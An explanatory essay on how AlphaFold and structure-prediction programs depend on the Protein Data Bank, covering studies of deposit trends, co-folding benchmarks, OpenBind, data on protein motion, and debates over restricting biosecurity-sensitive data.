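*Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026) compares several programs at predicting how antibodies bind their targets and finds that those with more training do better. This is weaker evidence that collecting more structures helps, because the paper's measure of training counts a structure again each time a program trains on it. The programs also differ in design and data quality, as the paper acknowledges.

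Other developers have made up for the shortage of experimental structures with predicted ones. *SeedFold* used 26.5 million training samples, 147 times the size of its experimental set, and outperformed AlphaFold 3 on most protein tasks. In *SimpleFold*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a general-purpose network on some 160,000 PDB structures and nearly 9 million predicted ones, without alignments or AlphaFold's specialised design. Accuracy tended to rise as they added predicted structures, and the largest version was competitive with leading programs. Both projects still depended on the archive, because the programs that made the predictions were trained on it. SimpleFold also uses evolutionary data indirectly, because its information about each sequence comes from a language model trained on huge numbers of proteins.

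According to couteiral, Hassabis does not regard data as the main obstacle to further progress. How much data limits progress may depend on the task. *Ablating Design Choices for Protein Ensemble Generators Across Structural Regimes* (2026) examined programs that predict the range of shapes a moving protein takes up, for which the PDB's mostly static structures are a poor guide. Adding components to the network made no detectable difference and even weakening it did little harm, but changing the source of the training data altered the results. Those data came from simulations and other approximations, because no archive of measured protein motion is nearly as large as the PDB.

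## What AlphaFold changed in the archive, and attempts to build comparable datasets

In July 2021 DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) published AlphaFold 2's predicted structures for about 350,000 proteins, including nearly all human ones. A year later they had published more than 200 million. By September 2026 EMBL-EBI's AlphaFold Protein Structure Database offered over 260 million, roughly a thousand for every experimental entry in the PDB. Anyone may use them, even commercially, as long as they credit the source.

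It makes sense to keep this collection separate from the PDB because its predictions have no measurements behind them. Readers can check a crystal structure against its structure factors, but a prediction comes only with AlphaFold's own estimate of its accuracy, called pLDDT, which scores each amino acid from 0 to 100. A score above 70 usually means the backbone is reliable, and one below 50 usually means the stretch has no fixed shape. Developers train new programs on predictions, as the SeedFold and SimpleFold teams did, but they need to know which structures are predicted, or their programs may learn AlphaFold's mistakes.

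### What laboratories deposit now

Free predictions might have made many experiments look pointless or made experiments easier. Researchers who studied this in 2026 reached partly conflicting conclusions.

In *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, the economists Mohnen and Gans (2026) followed 530,495 proteins from 2017 to 2025. All had entries in Swiss-Prot, a hand-checked protein catalogue, before 2017, but only 4.3% had an experimental structure by then. For each protein, they calculated coverage, the share of its amino acids that AlphaFold 2 predicts with a score of at least 70, which averaged 87%. They then compared how deposits changed after 2021 for proteins with high and low coverage. They adjusted for seven characteristics that might have changed the trend anyway, such as a protein's length and how much attention it had already received. They also left out SARS-CoV-2 proteins,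 as well as structures that one team had deposited in batches.

| Type of deposit | Full coverage compared with none | Top quarter compared with bottom quarter |
|---|---|---|
| All deposits | +40.8% | +14.3% |
| Follow-ups on proteins solved before 2017 | +63.8% | +21.3% |
| New shapes of a known protein | +41.3% | +14.5% |
| Structures with a biologically relevant ligand | +21.9% | +8.0% |
| First structure in a sequence family | −48.8% | −23.0% |
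| New folds | −62.0% | −31.5% |

Very few proteins have coverage near zero, so the right-hand column is a better guide to differences between real proteins. The ligand result is also only marginally significant.

Mohnen and Gans estimate a 31% fall in first structures of previously unsolved proteins after AlphaFold 2 appeared. They also found a fall when they reran the analysis as if it had appeared in 2016, so part of the decline must have started earlier. The new proteins that laboratories did solve were more likely to have a close relative in the archive. They argue that a prediction supplies a protein's basic shape, which reduces the reward for solving a new protein but also gives laboratories an inexpensive starting point for studying how a protein moves or what it binds.

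These percentages compare proteins with one another, so they do not mean that AlphaFold made the archive grow 41% faster. They also do not show whether the archive gained fewer new folds overall. If laboratories looking for new folds moved from well-predicted proteins to badly predicted ones, the comparison would show a fall even if the archive gained as many new folds as before. Such a move would be good for training data.

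If new folds are becoming rarer, later programs could perform worse, since the variety of the training data mattered more than its size in the OpenFold experiments. Mohnen and Gans treat this as a problem of incentives. Suppose a structure is worth τ to the people who will train future models, and the laboratory or its funder receives only a share θ of that value. The missing reward is (1 − θ)τ, which is largest for remote proteins if their structures are the most useful for training. Grants or prizes could make up the difference, much as the Protein Structure Initiative once paid for unfamiliar targets. But the harm may be modest, because new folds made up only 1.5% of the deposits in the study and AlphaFold already predicts most single chains well. Its successors are weaker on ligands and on changes of shape, and deposits of structures that show these rose.

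Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that the rate of new experimental structures across the archive had hardly changed. They caution that habit may play a part, because established scientists may prefer to continue the work they trained for. But crystallographers now often use a prediction as the starting model for proteins that have no relative with a solved structure. Outside structural biology, basic research on proteins that had no structure before AlphaFold rose by 15 to 40% relative to proteins that had one, but published early-stage drug research on them did not rise.

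Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) came close to contradicting Mohnen and Gans in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*. They grouped the proteins in 245,396 PDB entries by sequence, at a 70% similarity threshold, and called a structure novel if its group had no entry more than a year old. The novel share fell by 1.2 percentage points a year before AlphaFold 2. It then stopped falling, and by late 2024 it was 4.4 points above the earlier trend. The change was concentrated in papers that cite AlphaFold and in proteins that it predicts confidently.

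A share cannot fall below zero, so its decline was likely to level off at some point. The link with citations is also weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers who study unfamiliar proteins have the most reason to use AlphaFold.

The two studies disagree partly because their definitions differ. Proteins that share more than 30% of their sequence almost always have the same fold, so a protein can pass Sun and colleagues' test of novelty without adding a new fold. Sun and colleagues also cover the whole archive, whereas Mohnen and Gans leave out any protein that was not in Swiss-Prot before 2017. Some conflict remains, because Sun and colleagues found the recovery in well-predicted proteins, where Mohnen and Gans found no rise in first structures. According to Hill and Stein's summary of Jiarui Qian's working paper *AI in the lab* (2026), structural biologists moved away from well-predicted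 proteins, especially those with little demand from other researchers. So far AlphaFold has not reduced the flow of experimental structures, but whether it has made them more varied depends on how one measures variety.

### Ligands

AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure of a protein and its ligand together, which is known as co-folding, and several other programs now do the same. Early results were good. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) reports that AlphaFold 3 outperformed two other popular methods on a set of 428 complexes.

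Researchers later tested how much of this success depended on resemblance to the training data. In *Have protein-ligand cofolding methods moved beyond memorisation?*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2025) collected 2,600 complexes that the archive released after the programs' training cutoff. They scored each by how closely its ligand and binding pocket resembled something in the training data. AlphaFold 3, Protenix, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 all became much less accurate as the resemblance fell, and the researchers concluded that the programs largely memorise how ligands sit in binding pockets. Walters points out in *We Still Haven’t Found What We’re Looking For* that newer programs have the same weakness.

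Polaris' public version of the *Runs N' Poses* test set contains 2,073 of the complexes, sorted by their similarity to older structures on a scale from 0 to 100. Of these, 76 score below 20 and 1,470 score above 50. Most new ligand-bound structures therefore resemble old ones, so the archive's growth alone will not quickly fill the gap.

The University of Oxford and Diamond Light Source, Britain's national synchrotron, set up a consortium called OpenBind to produce the missing data, with £8 million from the British government. Its first release, in May 2026, contains X-ray data for 699 compounds bound to one protein, the 2A protease of the virus EV-A71, and binding strengths for 601 of them, according to the University of Oxford's *OpenBind releases first open dataset and AI model for drug discovery* (2026). Diamond Light Source's *OpenBind’s first data and model release marks a milestone*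 (2026) reports that the consortium made 800 measurements in seven months. At the archive's estimated replacement cost, the grant would pay for only about a hundred structures. OpenBind can work so cheaply because it uses the same protein repeatedly, but this is also the release's main limitation, since a model needs training data from many different binding pockets.

In August OpenBind followed with a general co-folding program, OpenBind-0, and 717 new ligand-bound structures to test it on. These cover the enzyme FatA and the polymerases that the dengue and Zika viruses use to copy their RNA. Colbert (2026), in *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery*, reports the results, which also include the EV-A71 protease. The program made 25 predictions for each ligand, and the main score counts a ligand as a success if any of the 25 is right.

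On the EV-A71 protease, OpenBind-0 succeeded for 92.2% of ligands, and its top-ranked prediction was right for 73.8%. On FatA, it succeeded for 28.2%, twice the score of an earlier OpenFold3 version but well below Protenix's 39.4%. Its success rate was 7.7% on the dengue polymerase and 6.7% on the Zika polymerase. The programs often put the ligand in the wrong pocket of these polymerases or gave the pocket the wrong shape. Colbert attributes this to the polymerases' flexibility and to how little they resemble the training data. The developers also tried further training on structures of small fragments bound to the same target, which helped in some cases but not others.

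OpenBind-0 was trained on PDB structures up to June 2025, so these results do not yet show whether OpenBind's own data improve programs. They suggest that adding more structures of the kind already in the PDB has limited value. Tamarind Bio's *Use OpenBind Online*, a software vendor's summary, notes that four extra years of PDB data helped mainly where they made the training set more similar to the test cases.

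Programs do better with new ligands on a single protein. In *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes*, AlphaFold 3, Boltz-2 and Chai-1 each placed more than half the ligands of one SARS-CoV-2 protein within 2 Å of their true position. That accuracy would already help a chemist improve a known drug candidate, but it would be less useful for starting work on an unfamiliar target.

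Five drug companies (AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda) are training OpenFold3 on their unpublished structures through federated learning. Each company keeps its structures on its own computers and shares only what the network has learned from them. R&D World reports that the companies have about five times as much structural data relevant to drug discovery as the PDB.

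In *AlphaFold Has a Data Problem*, Wych doubts that these collections will make much difference, because they contain more of the same kind of structure. This seems too pessimistic for ligands, since companies study compounds and pockets that the public archive may lack. A bigger drawback is that outsiders can neither check the private structures nor test their own programs on them.

### Motion

Wych's argument is stronger for protein motion. Crystallographers usually cool their crystals to about −175 °C to protect them from the X-rays and publish a single shape for each protein. In the body, proteins are warm and keep changing shape. Wych adds that models in the archive disagree with the X-ray measurements by about 25% on average. That figure compares calculated and measured scattering, not the positions of atoms, but part of the disagreement probably comes from describing a moving molecule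 as a still one.

The lack of data on motion also makes ligand binding harder to predict, because a pocket may open or change shape only when a ligand binds. This partly explains the failures on the dengue and Zika polymerases.

The Astera Institute, a private research funder, is trying to collect data on protein motion from crystals. In August 2025, Chou announced $5 million for the Diffuse Project in *From systems operators to systems architects* (2025). The project involves three American universities and scientists at several national laboratories and X-ray facilities. The copies of a protein in a crystal differ slightly in shape. The bright spots that crystallographers measure reflect the average shape. The variation produces a faint, spread-out signal called diffuse scattering, which crystallographers usually ignore because it is hard to interpret. The project aims to turn this signal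 into models of the range of shapes, and to make the method easy enough for ordinary laboratories to use.

If it succeeds, the data will come from experiments that laboratories perform anyway. Chou expects it could take seven to ten years for the data to begin accumulating quickly. Even then, the data will describe proteins packed in a crystal, where some movements may be impossible.

### The conditions for another PDB

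Chou credits the PDB's success to its size, common standards and openness, and to two further conditions. The archive was varied enough to reveal general principles, and crystallographers produced standardised data as a by-product of routine work, so each new structure added little to the cost. The second point understates the effort involved, because although the experiments were routine, getting people to deposit the results in a common format took decades of campaigning.

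In *AlphaFold*, an essay from the time of the 200-million release, Ewan Birney, then director of EMBL-EBI, gave a shorter list: AI talent, broad and truly open data maintained for the long term, and a well-run contest with open rules. Chou's list doesn't include a contest, although it would have been much harder to tell which methods worked without CASP. Neither list mentions the need for a well-posed problem. Mohnen and Gans observe that predicting a fold from a sequence is a clear computational task, whereas protein motion and binding have no equally clear formulation.

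Binding strength is a useful test of these conditions because much data is already public. ChEMBL, a database at EMBL-EBI, collects measurements from published papers. The developers of Boltz-2 trained it on 1.2 million binding values from various sources, but no advance comparable to AlphaFold 2's followed. A review of *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1-ligand complexes* concludes that co-folding was better at predicting the position and binding strength of known ligands, but that DOCK3.7, an older type of program, was better at picking out promising new compounds.

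The binding data are plentiful and come from routine work, but they are poorly standardised. Boltz-2's training values mix several quantities, including the IC50, which is the concentration of a compound that halves a protein's activity. The IC50 depends on how the laboratory ran the test, so two laboratories can correctly report different values for the same compound. Companies also keep many of their results private, and few measurements come with a structure. Only 3% of the deposits that Mohnen and Gans examined included a binding strength. OpenBind's plan addresses most of these problems by measuring structure and binding strength together with one procedure, publishing the results and holding blind contests.

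It cannot supply the evolutionary record that AlphaFold 2 relied on. Birney leaves this record out of his list, and Chou mentions alignments only in passing. Most drug molecules did not evolve alongside the proteins they bind, so researchers cannot infer where they attach from a collection of cheap sequences. A program that predicts how ligands bind may therefore need many more experimental examples than AlphaFold 2 did.

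Some biosecurity researchers want to restrict a small class of data. They fear that a model trained on data about dangerous viruses could help someone design a more contagious or deadly one, so they would give only vetted users access to the most sensitive data, such as measurements of how mutations affect a virus's spread. Some developers already leave data out of training. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, excluded viruses that infect animals and plants when it trained its genome model Evo 2. The case for openness is that people who develop vaccines and drugs need much of the same information. OpenBind started with a viral protein for this reason, and in September 2026 EMBL-EBI opened a portal for viruses with pandemic potential. The portal's new data include about 8,000 high-confidence predictions of how pairs of viral proteins fit together. Restricting existing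 structures would achieve little, since people around the world already have copies and a structure alone reveals little about how easily a virus spreads. Limits make more sense for unpublished measurements of transmissibility.
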